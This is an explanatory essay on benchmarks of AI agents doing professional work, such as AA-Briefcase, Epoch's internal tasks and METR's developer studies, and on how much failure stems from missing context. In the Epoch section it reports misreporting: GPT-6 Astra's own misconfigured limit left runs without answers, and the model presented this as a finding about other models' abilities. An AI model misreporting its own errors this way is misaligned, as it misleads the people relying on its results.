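The first four figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the last two from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. If all six figures cover the full set, the best system went from 6 acceptable projects to about 99 in roughly a year. Fable 5.1 had scored 17.9% in September, so more than half of that gain came with the last model.

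These projects require agents to gather little context for themselves. Each comes with the client's brief and input files, and reviewers checked that the instructions and materials were complete, according to *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* by the research group Epoch AI. In one project, the client wants a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, and supplies a photograph and a table of measurements for the existing ring. In another, the agent has to animate a 60-second advertisement for a tree-care company, and the only input is a recording of the voiceover. For the mid-2026 tests, the agents also had a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project.

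Most of the failures came from a lack of skill. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. Asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a good-looking picture, but its 3D model was a malformed block. More information about the client wouldn't have fixed either problem. The time a project takes a person was also a poor guide to how hard it was for the models. They couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they finished in minutes some coding projects that would take a person hours.

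Agents were also poor at judging their own work. The Center for AI Safety added a second agent to act as a demanding client and send work back for revision, because the first tended to be too easily satisfied. It also built an automated judge, which accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people had accepted 6.3%. The context needed to catch the fake bathroom picture was in the folder, but a judge has to open the 3D file to see it, and an agent that can't operate the software reliably won't do so.

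### Finding requirements among thousands of files

AA-Briefcase, a test of office work by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, requires agents to do far more searching. The company's *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes four simulated projects, each lasting several weeks, in data science, product management, banking operations and heavy industry strategy. They contain 91 tasks and nearly 2,000 files, including archives of more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages, some of which contradict one another. An agent might have to produce a financial model or a board presentation, and some of the requirements are in the files.

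The best system at the launch in June, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks. The score is this low partly because missing one requirement fails the whole task. A system that met each of ten independent requirements 90% of the time would meet all ten only 35% of the time. But on 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met more than half the requirements, so many of the failures were serious.

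Artificial Analysis also worked out how many files an agent had to read to meet each requirement. The stronger models failed to meet about 45% of the requirements that needed only the prompt and about 60% of those that needed five or more files. If the two groups were otherwise equally hard, finding and combining the files would account for about a quarter of the failures in the second group. Finding the files probably accounts for less than that, since drawing a conclusion from five documents usually takes more analysis too.

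Weaker models often missed relevant files or delivered something unusable. Stronger models more often overlooked some of the requirements, including ones stated in the task itself. This problem is separate from failing to search, and better access to the company's records wouldn't fix it.

Scores have since risen. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 meets 66.1% of the requirements on the current version of the test and GPT-6 Astra meets 52.0%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 rank ahead of Fable 5.2 overall on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, but the overall ranking also rewards good analysis and presentation, so the share of requirements met is the better measure of whether a system found what it needed.

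In other tests too, systems often succeed but aren't yet dependable. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes AA-AnalystAgent, a test in which a model has to choose the right figures from real spreadsheets and reports. One question asks what California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. Requiring five correct answers is demanding, since a model with a 91% chance of getting any question right on each attempt would score about the same.

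Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* reports scores on a test where each task creates a tiny company with its own customer records, inbox and spreadsheets. The agent gets a request like those an operations worker would get, and Zapier scores only the final state of the company's data, not the agent's account of what it did. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 53.9% and Fable 5.2 scores 51.4%. An agent asked to speed up a shop's refunds would have to do this sort of work once it understood the problem.

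### Judgment about real work at Epoch

In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho gave the best agents three tasks that people had done at Epoch. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get an acceptable result, but the agents failed all three. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, he says he chose tasks that would be hard for AI, such as ones requiring planning and taste.

Epoch then built a larger collection of tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would an employee's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026) say that the tasks require a model to gather context and use tools. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would still have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

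Two of the failures happened even though the systems had relevant context. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported this as an important finding about the models' abilities. It didn't lack any context, since it had chosen the limit itself and the evidence of the mistake was in its own results. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still made a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a clean and simple one.

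A commenter on the article saw a resemblance to early results on the Remote Labor Index, where 45.6% of failures were work below a professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed work.

In November, Epoch tested six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the criteria, 17 percentage points fewer than Fable 5.2, although the two score nearly the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

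"None on any task" is a less damning result than it sounds, because a collection that drops tasks once a system can do them will be left with tasks that systems fail. Before the October report, Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Epoch now partly automates that work.

In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz similarly complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted it to do. This is one reviewer's impression, but it would help explain why Astra does so much better on benchmarks than on Epoch's tasks.

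The failed experiment supports the view that these systems have the context and lack only judgment, but the cluttered chart is harder to classify. An Epoch designer has probably received comments on many drafts, and so knows why the published charts look as they do. The examples show the design decisions but not the reasons for them. What looks like poor taste may partly be a lack of private context, which could be tested by giving the same examples to a good designer who had never worked at Epoch.

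### Newcomers and insiders

In a study published in 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, timed people fixing issues in its own software. Outside contractors, who were new to the code, took between 5 and 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

Context may not explain the whole gap. METR timed only a handful of issues, and the maintainers may also have been better programmers than the contractors. But a difference in talent alone is unlikely to make a competent programmer 18 times slower. The contractors probably spent most of their time learning how the software worked and what a good fix would look like.

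This affects claims that an AI system can do a certain number of hours of human work. A system that completes the 6-hour job above can do most of a contractor's working day, but only 20 minutes of a maintainer's. METR suggested that its estimates of how long a task AI agents can handle are closer to the work of people with little context than to that of experienced insiders.

Also in 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they had contributed to for about five years on average. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although they had expected it to make them faster and still believed afterwards that it had. METR thought one likely reason was that the developers already knew their projects very well, while the AI tools lacked much of that unwritten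 knowledge.

The result is now mainly of historical interest because it concerns the tools of early 2025. In February 2026, METR reported a second experiment with newer tools. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took 4% less, though both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. METR believed that these figures understated the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and some held back the tasks for which they most wanted to use it. Despite the uncertainty, a gain for people who know their code that well suggests that the tools had become much better at navigating it.

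The Remote Labor Index comes fairly close to comparing systems with newcomers who have the same information, since the freelancers were presumably outsiders to most of their clients' businesses. Epoch's employee standard is much harder to meet because it includes what people have learned by working there. That makes it reasonable for deciding whether to replace an employee, but failing it doesn't show that a system is less general than a capable stranger. Epoch's contractor standard is a better test of generality, and two systems met it on one task.

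Newcomers get faster with experience, however. In an invented example, a contractor takes six hours to fix her first issue and 10% less time on each issue than on the one before, while an AI system takes an hour every time. The contractor is faster from the 19th issue onwards. This example illustrates Dwarkesh Patel's argument about learning on the job. Whether the argument applies depends on how much the system's notes help it speed up.

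AA-Briefcase can't settle that question, although its tasks build on one another for weeks. The agent does each task in a separate run and doesn't receive the work it submitted earlier. A person in week six of such a project would remember which of two contradictory spreadsheets had turned out to be wrong in week two. The agent has to work that out again from the files, if they contain enough information.

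### What isn't in any file

Even a perfect search finds only what somebody has recorded. A talk summarised by AI Engineer (2025) makes this point about security analysts, lawyers and accountants. Their records omit many of their assumptions, much of what they know about their organisation, and their smaller judgments. A file may contain an accountant's final figure but not the two methods she rejected or the fact that a client would have objected to one of them.

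In the shop with the late refunds, no email mentions the finance manager's rule, so an agent has to suspect it from the jump in refund times at £200 and ask. If it found an old staff manual promising all refunds within two days, it could easily conclude, wrongly, that somebody was being slow. Recorded context can be out of date, and the people who know that may never have thought to write it down.

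Asking the manager would reveal the rule, but not what the owner wants to do about it. The agent can also help the owner decide, perhaps by estimating the consequences of several policies from the dates and amounts of past refunds and the fraud the shop suffered before the checks began. The figures below are invented.

| Check refunds above | Refunds delayed each month | Expected fraud each month |
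|---|---|---|
| £200 | 40 | £100 |
| £500 | 12 | £450 |
| No checks | 0 | £2,000 |

Raising the limit to £500 would spare 28 customers a month a long wait, at a cost of £350 in extra fraud, or £12.50 for each customer spared. The owner may never have thought about how much it is worth to spare a customer that wait, and may decide only after seeing that figure. The owner may also reject all three policies and ask for one that exempts regular customers, a preference the owner did not have when the agent began its search.
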